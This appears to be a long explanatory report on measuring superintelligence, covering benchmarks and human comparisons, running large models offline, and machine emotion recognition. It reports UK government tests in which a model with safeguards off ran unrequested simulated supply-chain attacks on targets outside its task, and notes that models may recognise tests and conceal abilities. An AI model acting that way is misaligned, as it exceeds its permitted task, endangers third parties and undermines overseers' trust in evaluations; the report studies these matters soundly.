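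The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which it uses for every model. The higher score came from a harness that let the model use OpenAI's own features for managing its context, the material it can take into account at one time. The lower figure is the fair one for comparing models, but the higher figure is more relevant to what people can now build, since anyone who uses the model can use those features too. Even a score of 99.9% shows only that a system can do what ordinary people do.

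METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need. GPT-4's horizon at a 50% success rate was three and a half minutes. In May 2026 METR put the figure for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that METR's current tasks can't give reliable estimates above 16 hours.

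Time horizons are much shorter when the agent has to succeed more often. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. Both figures are now old. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the 80% horizon doubles about every four months. If that continues, agents will become reliable on long tasks. But a time horizon only measures whether an agent can finish work that a skilled person can finish, not whether it does the work better.

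The institute has also tested how well models attack computer networks. In September 2026 it reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, carried out a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In such an attack, the hacker tampers with software that the real targets rely on. The attacks were simulated, but nobody had asked for them and the targets were outside the task, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The figures therefore reflect the models' inclinations as well as their skill, and they include no comparison with human hackers.

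A system that succeeds 29% of the time is too unreliable to replace an accountant, but it could still be dangerous as an attacker, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each run were independent, ten runs at 29.2% would give a 97% chance of at least one successful attack, compared with 48% at 6.3%. This is one reason why people who define superintelligence by power worry less about gaps in a system's abilities.

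### Persuasion

Most benchmarks compare models with a few people or none. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more careful comparison, with four preregistered experiments and 18,978 conversations in all. In the first experiment, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a British policy proposal. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI that argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

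The researchers tried to find people who could win. They held a three-week tournament for 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the top tenth back. They also hired 56 competitive debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and let them choose the issues and prepare for about eight hours. The best persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group moved opinion relative to the control group.

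| Persuaders | Shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters were coached for about eight hours with a tool that showed them how well their earlier conversations had worked and what the AI would have said at any point. They may have improved slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the researchers' estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the AI's average.

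The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI sent 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can deliver. Conversations with more checkable factual claims moved opinion further, and the accuracy of the claims seemed to matter little. This advantage is closer to Bostrom's speed superintelligence than to his quality superintelligence, since the AI gained nothing detectable from choosing better arguments. The AI still has a real lead wherever people argue by text, because nobody has to slow it down outside an experiment.

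In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. The participants were also volunteers talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. The canvassers could not use their voices or faces. The experiments show that AI is better than experts at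 temporarily changing opinions by text. They are weaker evidence about AI's ability to manipulate people into seriously harmful actions, which ControlAI lists as a warning sign, because nobody asked the participants to do anything harmful.

### Open-ended research

The tests so far had a clear goal set by someone else and a definite way to check whether the system had reached it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks with neither. The tasks were the central research questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the findings. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect that the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for.

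For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for graphics processors. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference, which an author of the original paper then reviewed. The agent's two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents failed at deciding what to do. Each started with its most ambitious idea, tested it on small or artificial data, and dropped it when the results were poor, so both ended with their weakest ideas. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after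 five.

More time or money would probably not have helped, because neither agent spent even half of its model budget. Better criticism might not have helped either, because the AI reviewers available to the agents found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. In fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance. But the agents treated serious and minor faults alike, narrowing their claims and adding caveats when they should have started again.

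Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues include Kapoor and Narayanan, whose essay on AI as normal technology predicts slow progress of this kind, though the group published the reviews so that others could judge. A repeat of one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so they probably weren't due to one poor model. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, and the group plans to test some of them. For now, the result is good evidence that the agents' abilities are uneven. They could do work that most engineers would find demanding, but they misjudged things that a supervisor would expect a doctoral student to notice.

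### A score built from ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) propose a single score for how near a system is to general ability, which lists of successes and failures don't measure. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. They choose what to test using Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists have built from about a century of data on which test results correlate. They divide the classification into ten abilities and adapt the tests that psychologists give to people. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

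| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed on simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

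The scores on separate abilities are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, which people do without effort. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide such gaps with workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". A model that can't form lasting memories can take in a very long text at the start of each task, and one that recalls facts unreliably can search the web. They say the first workaround uses a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. A similar workaround probably contributed to GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which depended on features for managing context.

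*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the ten results because strength in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point about their own method. A system could score 90 in total but zero for storing memories, leaving it with a kind of amnesia, so they advise reporting all ten results. The objection applies only to scores below 100, however. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes, a system can't pass by doing well on only some of the abilities. That paper finds a different gap in the definition, which doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

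The score can't identify a superintelligence. Mathematics is worth at most 10 points, so a model that outdid every mathematician would score no higher there than a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, in words close to Bostrom's. They also list kinds of AI that might arrive before AGI, including one that could carry out multi-stage attacks on power grids or financial systems. That list would interest the lawmakers more than the score would.

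### A margin over the experts

In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) ranks systems from fixed automation at level 0 to full AGI at level 4 and superintelligence at level 5. The name refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the energy they use. Chojecki scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten measures, such as autonomy, planning, memory and coordination. He combines the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so a zero on any measure makes the result zero. Combined this way, GPT-5's ten results from Hendrycks and colleagues would give zero, because it scored zero for storing memories.

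To reach level 5, a system has to beat teams of human experts, or the best automated systems, in every family of tasks. Chojecki judges each family by a margin:

m = d / (s / √n)

Here d is the system's average lead over the experts on a scale from 0 to 1, s is the standard deviation of that lead from task to task, and n is the number of tasks. The standard error, s / √n, estimates how far the measured lead is likely to be from the true one. Chojecki suggests the system should pass if m is at least 2.

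| Average lead d | Standard deviation s | Tasks n | Standard error | Margin m | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 36 | 0.05 | 2.0 | Passes |
| 0.006 | 0.30 | 10,000 | 0.003 | 2.0 | Passes |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 5 | 0.134 | 1.9 | Fails |

Leads of 0.10 and 0.006 both pass, although the first is substantial and the second is too small for anyone to notice in use. A lead of 0.25 fails when it is measured on only five tasks, the fewest that Chojecki allows in a family, because five are too few to rule out luck. The rule measures how confidently testers can detect a lead, not how large the lead is. That is a sensible way to decide whether a system is better than experts at all, but it doesn't show whether the system is far better, as superintelligence is supposed to be.

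Testers could fix this by also requiring a minimum lead. For example, they could subtract two standard errors from the measured lead and check whether at least 0.05 remains. A system with a true lead of 0.10 would then pass with 144 tasks, and a system with a lead of 0.006 would never pass. Someone would still have to choose the minimum, and so decide how much better "far better" is.

Chojecki also requires a level 5 system to coordinate well with other agents, work cheaply, add new tools to itself, and keep improving without a serious slowdown. These conditions would exclude many systems that barely outperform experts, but none sets a minimum margin. Chojecki presents the scale as theory and has not applied it to any real system.

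### Testing above human level

Benchmarks stop being useful when systems approach a perfect score. FrontierMath Tier 4 stayed useful for about fourteen months. Once a model solves every problem, a benchmark can't distinguish a slightly better successor from a vastly better one. Chojecki's rule has the same weakness, because if the experts average 0.97 out of 1, no system can beat them by more than 0.03.

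Epoch AI avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one index, so that harder tests can take over from easier ones. GPT-5 scored 150 on the index in August 2025, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.71 in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.48 in June. The uncertainty ranges of the last two overlap almost completely, so the June record might be noise. The index shows that models are improving, but it compares them only with one another, not with people.

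Good human comparisons are scarce because they are expensive and hard to interpret. *OSWorld* (Xie and colleagues, 2024) is a test of 369 everyday computer tasks, of which people completed about 72%. They were computer science students who hadn't used the software before, so a model that scores above 72% may still be worse than someone who uses it every day. Hackenburg and colleagues needed a three-week tournament, dozens of elite debaters and canvassers paid £140 an hour to make a convincing comparison for one skill.

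Marking is a more serious problem, because a model that knows more than the specialists who wrote the answers can lose marks for being right. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), by Phan and colleagues, consists of 2,500 very difficult questions written by specialists, and a model's score is the share of its answers that match theirs. FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicts about 29% of the official answers to the chemistry and biology questions. Epoch's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath similarly dealt with errors in 42% of its problems.

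Where no official answer exists, testers have to rely on expert judgement, which varies even for ordinary human work. Kirgis and colleagues recount that NeurIPS twice had two committees assess the same papers independently, and found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Reviewers who disagree this much about their colleagues' work are poorly placed to judge ideas that no person would have had.

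Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents about the evaluation, partly because they think hiding evaluations from capable models is becoming infeasible. A model that recognises a test might behave differently than it would in use, and could in principle conceal an ability, so the scores of more capable models could be less trustworthy.

Some abilities can be tested however far a system surpasses people, because the result doesn't depend on an expert's opinion. A computer can check a formal proof that no mathematician could have found. The rules of a game determine who has won, so people can see that a chess engine beats every grandmaster without understanding its moves. Games also make it easier to study failure. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff wrote a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents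 compare it with the models' recorded reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

Chojecki includes a test that scores forecasts by the squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened. Suppose a system gives probabilities of 90% and 80% to two events that happen, and 30% to one that doesn't. Its errors are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09, for an average of about 0.047. Someone who always said 50% would average 0.25. Chojecki's measure is 1 minus the system's average divided by 0.25, or about 0.81. The test works even if no person could have made the forecasts, though the testers have to wait for the outcomes.

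Developers can also train models most easily on work that can be checked automatically, which probably helps explain why mathematics and coding have improved so fast. If so, benchmarks overstate general ability, because the tasks easiest to test are also the ones models have had the most chance to learn. The poor research papers are what one would expect from models with much less practice at choosing questions and judging when an approach has failed.

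### Results that would change minds

Low scores on a new benchmark are weaker evidence of permanent gaps than they seem, because benchmark makers have usually searched for things that models do badly. Phan and colleagues, for instance, kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong. A better test would sample its tasks from work that people actually do and fix them before anyone tried them on a model. If each new model passed the ordinary tasks its predecessor had failed but failed others instead, belief in a general scale would become hard to defend. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months, which points the other way, at least for one kind of task.

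Those who expect gaps to persist should change their minds if one system does well on its first attempt at several such tests in unrelated fields. Kirgis and colleagues, or others, could supply similar evidence by repeating the research experiment with perhaps twenty unpublished questions from different sciences, if the original authors accepted most of the resulting papers. Kelly could still say that intelligence has many dimensions, but he would have to concede that one system was ahead on every dimension tested.

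Neither outcome would do much to change the minds of Sanders, Casar or ControlAI, whose case depends on whether people can stop a system from doing harm. They would have reason to reconsider if defenders reliably contained the most capable models for several years with the models' safeguards switched off. A single attack that a government could not stop would strengthen their case, even if the system behind it couldn't write an acceptable research paper.

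## Whether such a system could work without a network connection

Some of the jobs that explainers imagine for a superintelligence, such as deep-sea work, would leave it with a slow network connection or none. People who say that a system "works without connectivity" may mean that the model runs on hardware at the site, that it stays useful there without fresh information, outside tools or other copies of itself, or that it never needs a data centre, even for training. Plenty of existing models run locally, but nobody is publicly known to have trained a highly capable one without a data centre.

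### Memory, bandwidth and power

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor has to fetch the model's parameters from memory and combine them with numbers that represent the text so far. The memory therefore has to hold all the parameters, and its bandwidth, the rate at which it delivers data, limits how fast the model can write. When the model reads a prompt, the processor can handle all the tokens in parallel and use each parameter many times once it has fetched it, so reading speed depends mostly on calculation, as *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) explains. Epoch AI finds that bandwidth, not calculation, is often the bottleneck when models are in use.

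Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is a very large model that anyone can download. Mistral offered a preview through its own service on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The model has about a trillion parameters and 128 "experts", parts of the network that specialise during training. At each step it uses only four of them, plus one that it always uses, so about 52 billion parameters are active for each token.

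People who run models on their own machines often compress the parameters to about 4 bits each, or half a byte, at some cost in quality. For a machine that reads its memory at 800 GB a second, the arithmetic is:

- Memory for the weights: 1 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 500 GB
- Data read for each token: 52 billion × 0.5 bytes = 26 GB
- Highest speed: 800 ÷ 26 = about 31 tokens a second

That is roughly 23 words a second, several times faster than people read. Epoch AI estimates that 4-bit models average 0.54 bytes per parameter in practice, which raises the memory to 540 GB and lowers the speed to about 28 tokens a second. A model of the same size without experts would use every parameter for every token and write fewer than two tokens a second on this machine.

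Speculative decoding can raise speeds above this ceiling. A small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all in one pass, which Epoch AI found can double the speed. Speeds can also fall below the ceiling, because a model this large has to be spread over several chips that must exchange results for every token. Epoch calls the delay in these exchanges a critical bottleneck. A system with no internet connection may therefore still depend on a very fast network between its own chips.

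Few people could run this model at home. A top gaming card has 32 GB of memory, so the weights alone would take 17 cards. All the examples in Mistral's documentation use eight graphics processors (GPUs), news.at reports. A server with eight data-centre GPUs draws roughly 10 to 15 kilowatts, about as much as five electric ovens, and needs a lot of cooling. But it fits in a single rack, and a ship or a hospital could run one with no outside network connection.

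Much less memory can be enough. *Kimi K2.6, Qwen, and Gemma 4*, a post on a personal blog, reports that trillion-parameter models can run on a Mac with 96 GB by offloading, which means keeping most of the experts in slower storage and loading them as needed. If four-fifths of each token's 26 GB has to come from a 7 GB/s drive, a token takes about three seconds and a 1,000-token answer about 50 minutes. Keeping the most frequently used experts in memory would reduce these times.

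### What already runs offline

Small models run on phones. Tomasz Tunguz, a technology investor, writes that Google's free Gemma 4 E4B runs entirely on a phone and matches GPT-4o, released 23 months earlier, on a set of short programming exercises called HumanEval. He estimates that the number of parameters needed for GPT-4o's score has fallen 450-fold, but this depends on the size of GPT-4o, which OpenAI has not published. Matching GPT-4o on short exercises also does not imply matching it on other tasks.

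Laptops can run considerably more. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) compares the best open-weight models that the most expensive MacBook Pro could run in May 2024 and in May 2026. The laptop had 128 GB of memory both times, but the score rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, which misuses the index, because a model that scores 20 is not twice as intelligent as one that scores 10 in any clear sense. The gain is still large, and it came from better models and heavier compression rather than more memory.

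Local models can also act as agents. In *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now*, Couch (2026) asked each model to find some lines of code in a project, move them into a new function, and replace the old code with a call to it. Each model had ten tries, and automatic tests checked the results. Among models small enough to run on Couch's laptop, the success rate rose from 0% to 90% in four months. Couch jokes about how simple the test is, and a single task can't support much, but the model could do all of it with files and tools on the laptop.

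In 2025 Google DeepMind released a robot-control model that runs on the robot itself, which avoids the delay of sending camera images to a distant computer and waiting for instructions. Running the model on the robot does not by itself show how well the robot works.

Air-gapped installations are computers kept physically separate from all outside networks, usually for secrecy. Any open-weight model can run in one, given enough hardware, and a company could run its own closed model the same way. An air gap does not in itself make a model reason any worse, because the owner can install as much hardware as the budget and power supply allow. Any model that fits the available hardware can work offline, so this ability does not distinguish a superintelligence from other systems.

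### How far small models trail

People who want a capable model on one ordinary machine have to accept an older standard of performance. In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best models in the world with the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. After setting aside memory for the text and for overheads, Epoch calculated that the card had room for about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits. On average, the small models trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months, depending on the measure:

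| Measure | Average lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond, very hard science questions | 7.4 |
| LM Arena, users' votes between pairs of answers | 12.4 |

The combined score includes the other two tests, so the first three rows are not independent. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, and the much longer lag in users' votes is consistent with that. However, small models were gaining faster in the votes, at 125 points a year against 80 for the frontier. They can't gain faster indefinitely, because they would eventually overtake large models, and any company that could improve small models that quickly would presumably use the same methods on its large ones.

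Newer figures suggest that the lag had not changed much by early 2026. In February, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash scored about 145 on Epoch AI's combined index, a level OpenAI's o3 had passed about ten months earlier. Qwen 3.5 Flash is the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model that would fit on the same card. The uncertainty range for its score is 141 to 151, so the true lag could be much shorter or longer.

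Open-weight models too large for one consumer machine also trail closed models, but by less. Epoch found in May 2026 that the best of them had been four months behind on average since January. The gap is wider on some skills. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it was 6–7 months on hacking tests in October 2026, and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate for hacking was four to seven months, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Taken at face value, the overall figures imply that fitting a model onto one gaming card adds two to eight months to the four-month lag of open-weight models.

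Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecast that one 32 GB gaming card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, about 19 times as many as fit on the card. By one measure the forecast has already come true. Tunguz reports that Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, a point above GLM-5.2. Perhaps Osman was too cautious, or perhaps the index overrates small models. The score also doesn't measure how long an answer takes. In one of Tunguz's tests, a local model with 35 billion parameters used 993 tokens for a one-line answer about how to sort a message.

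### What a disconnected system gives up

A model's knowledge stops when its training stops. Web search covers much of the gap, but an offline system has to rely on a reference library stored on its own drive. The text of the English Wikipedia compresses to roughly 25 GB, less than a twentieth of the space that Mistral Large 4 needs. A stored library can't include this morning's prices or a software flaw found yesterday, so the lack of a connection is the greatest disadvantage in work that depends on recent events, such as trading or cyber defence.

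Several of the advantages that Genewein and colleagues list for digital systems over brains, such as faster thinking and a larger working memory, depend only on the hardware on site. Sharing what copies have learned needs bandwidth if the copies are in different places. If two copies of a 500 GB model average all the changes that experience has made to each, sending one full set of parameters over a gigabit-per-second connection takes more than an hour. Written messages need almost no bandwidth, since a copy that writes 31 tokens a second produces only about a hundred bytes a second. Copies could therefore divide up work over a very poor link, but they could not merge what they had learned very often.

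More bandwidth can't remove the delays caused by distance. A radio signal takes about four hours to reach Neptune. Copies in the same building avoid both bandwidth limits and long delays, and an air-gapped site with many servers would keep nearly every listed advantage.

### What the best performance uses

A gaming card and a data centre differ more in how fast they run a model, and for how many tasks at once, than in which models they can run. The chip-research firm SemiAnalysis reports up to 500 tokens a second for a single user on GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters, with one server of Nvidia B200 chips generating the output (SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe the software that made this possible). That is about sixteen times the 31 tokens a second of the 800 GB/s machine in the example. The difference matters more for models that reason at length before answering. According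 to Epoch AI, some averaged 20,000 tokens per answer in 2025, which would take about 11 minutes at 31 tokens a second and 40 seconds at 500. Long reasoning also takes up memory. By Epoch's figures, a 20,000-token text needs about 15 GB on the gaming card, which leaves room for roughly 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion.

Running many agents at once is harder still. If 1,200 agents, the number in the July 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, took turns on the 800 GB/s machine, each would get a new token about every 39 seconds. Serving them together is far more efficient, because the machine can read the whole model once, in about 0.6 seconds, and use it for every agent. But each agent's text needs its own memory. If each text needed as much as Epoch allowed for a short text on the gaming card, 1,200 agents would need about 8,500 GB, or 17 times as much as the model.

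Data centres are much cheaper per token because they have the memory and the customers to use each reading of the model many times. Mistral charges $2.10 for a million tokens of output from Mistral Large 4, while the single machine, working for one person, would need about nine hours to write them.

The companies with the best models are using more hardware. The largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had a power capacity of about 946 megawatts in September 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, enough for roughly 60,000 of the eight-GPU servers described above. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At OpenAI, the value of researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Much of this spending pays for serving customers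 and running experiments, so it is poor evidence of what one copy of a model needs. It more strongly suggests that companies with a frontier model find it worthwhile to run many copies for a long time.

The dependence on data centres is clearest in training. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. A top gaming card performs about 10^14 operations a second, so it would need about 1,800 years to do the same training, even if the model fitted in its memory. Epoch also calculates that developers need around six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. After four years at that rate, the same card would need about 17 months to train an equally capable model. The card might still have too little memory to hold that model, and the leading models would be more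 capable by then.

Small models share this dependence. Developers often train them on the outputs of larger models, a method called distillation, which Epoch names as one reason why small models have kept up. A model that runs offline on a phone may therefore have gained much of its ability from computation in a data centre. That hardly matters to its user unless the model has to keep learning, in which case it would need hardware on site for training as well as for use.

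### How small a superhuman system could be

A human brain runs on about 20 watts and needs no network, so human-level intelligence does not physically require a data centre. This is only weak evidence about chips, which work quite differently, and it is no evidence about how much hardware a mind far above the human level would need.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but that much of the progress at the top came from more expensive models. If both trends continue, the first generally superhuman system will probably need a lot of hardware, and later ones with the same abilities will need far less. If hardware needs fell as fast as prices, a system that took a hundred servers would fit on one after two to three years. Hardware needs may fall more slowly, because some of the drop in prices comes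 from economic forces and better chips.

The answer also depends on the definition of superintelligence. A single AI much more capable than any person might fit on one server, but a system that met the much higher DeepMind standard by running many copies would need hardware for all of them.

Nobody can measure the smallest superhuman system before one exists. In November 2026 Epoch reported on a trial of six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Until then, some measurements would narrow the range of possible sizes. Testers could give models of many sizes from the same month tasks their developers had not seen, without a network connection but with a local library. If small models failed mainly for lack of facts, the library would close most of the gap between small and large models.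 If the small models still failed, size would matter for something other than storing facts.

The most useful measurement would be the time horizons of models that fit on one consumer machine. Epoch's estimate of a 6 to 12 month lag is based on short questions and users' votes, while the abilities that current systems lack show up mostly in long, open-ended work. If the lag stayed under a year as tasks grew from hours to weeks, a superhuman model on one machine could plausibly follow the first one in a data centre within about a year. If the lag widened with task length, the wait could be much longer, and a generally superhuman system that small might never arrive.

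## Whether machines can read emotion from faces and voices

Lyons-Cunha attributes emotional understanding to a superintelligence, and Bostrom's 1998 definition requires social skills. People who claim that AI can already read emotion may mean different things. A program that labels a face as smiling has classified an expression, and if it concludes that the person is happy, it has inferred a feeling. A language model that reads about someone whose unpleasant boss has left, and answers that the person is probably relieved, has reasoned about emotion from a written description. Whether a machine could feel emotions itself is a question about consciousness that Bostrom kept out of his definition.

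Current systems classify expressions well in good conditions, and language models do better than most people on written tests about emotion. Inferring what a particular person feels is harder, because researchers disagree about how much a face or voice reveals.

### How recognition systems work

Developers train a neural network on thousands of photographs, video clips or voice recordings, each with a label such as "angry". The network learns which features help predict the labels, such as the shape of a mouth or changes in pitch. Given a new face or voice, it produces a probability for each label. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) cites the example of Microsoft's Emotion API, a commercial service that offered seven emotions and "neutral".

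Other systems rate emotions on two scales, valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how energetic it is). Sadness is unpleasant and low in arousal. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so a system that uses only these scales can hardly tell a frightened person from an angry one.

Some software reports only how a face moves, by automating the Facial Action Coding System. This system gives a number to each visible movement, such as 4 for lowered brows and 12 for raised lip corners. According to the usual theory, a genuinely happy smile combines 12 with 6 (raised cheeks), and an angry scowl combines 4, 5, 7 and 23. The codes describe movements and do not identify feelings. Human coders need many weeks of training to use the system.

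The software's accuracy depends heavily on the images. Barrett and colleagues report that it agrees with expert coders about 99% of the time on well-lit, posed photographs taken from the front if its training and test images come from the same database, and about 90% if they come from different ones. In a 2017 competition that tested 38 programs on photographs from everyday life, accuracy was below 83%.

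Even 83% may overstate how well the programs detect movements. If a movement appears in 10% of photographs, a program that never reports it is right 90% of the time. That program would score zero on F1, a stricter measure that combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real movements detected. The F1 in the competition was below 0.65 out of 1. Image recognition has improved a lot since 2017, so today's scores are probably higher.

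### Where the labels come from

Emotion labels usually come from actors, who perform a feeling on request, or from annotators, who watch a recording and choose a word for it. IEMOCAP, a widely used set of recorded conversations between actors, combines the two. Several annotators judged each utterance, and researchers usually treat the majority's choice as correct, though the actor may not have felt the emotion performed. Barrett and colleagues object to calling such scores "accuracy" because they measure agreement between people.

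Posed faces also differ from spontaneous ones. When researchers asked students in several countries to show how they express an emotion, the students came much closer to the textbook faces than people do when they react spontaneously. One explanation is that people pose the expressions they believe they make. A system trained on such poses would then learn what people believe their expressions look like.

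Better acting makes the link between emotion and facial expression less regular. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate consistency. In *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, participants could imitate photographs of all the textbook expressions, but when they had only a scenario, the expected expression stood out clearly only for happiness and surprise.

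People recognise expressions better when the face belongs to someone from their own cultural group, so annotators from one country will probably label their compatriots' expressions more accurately than those of foreigners. A network trained on those labels would learn the annotators' mistakes, and a test that used the same annotators would count those mistakes as correct answers.

### The dispute over the signal

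The best-known theory of facial expression comes from the American psychologist Paul Ekman, who built on Darwin's work. *Facial Expressions and Self-Reported Emotions When Viewing Nature Images* recounts that Ekman found high agreement between people from Western and Eastern cultures about which emotion word fitted which face. He concluded that six basic emotions are common to all cultures: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020), in *The emotion–facial expression link*, point out that if emotions are hardwired and faces display them, recognising an emotion does not depend on who is looking. They contrast this with the constructivist view that emotions are socially constructed. Ekman's theory is more convenient for developers because it implies that a system's reading of a face can be correct or incorrect.

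Ekman's agreement results concern how people label faces. A central question in a review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four co-authors is whether faces move in the predicted way when people feel an emotion. The review covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Barrett and her co-authors assessed whether each expression is reliable, meaning, for example, that angry people usually scowl, and specific, meaning that people who are not angry seldom do.

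For reliability, the review draws on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, by the Spanish psychologists Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols. Their 2018 meta-analysis covered 47 studies with 3,599 participants. Their later one, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), separated complete expressions from partial ones.

| Year | What the meta-analysis measured | Average |
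|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Share of emotional episodes in which the predicted face appeared | 0.19 |
| 2018 | Correlation between the strength of the face and a measure of the emotion | 0.32 |
| 2021 | Co-occurrence of emotion and face, complete expressions only | 0.13 |
| 2021 | Co-occurrence of emotion and face, partial expressions included | 0.23 |
| 2021 | Correlation between the strength of the face and of the reported emotion | 0.30 |

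Three published estimates of how often people scowl when angry differ, but all are below half. Barrett gave about 25% in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019). For adults in urban cultures, Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives 30%, and Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* gives 35%, which includes partial scowls.

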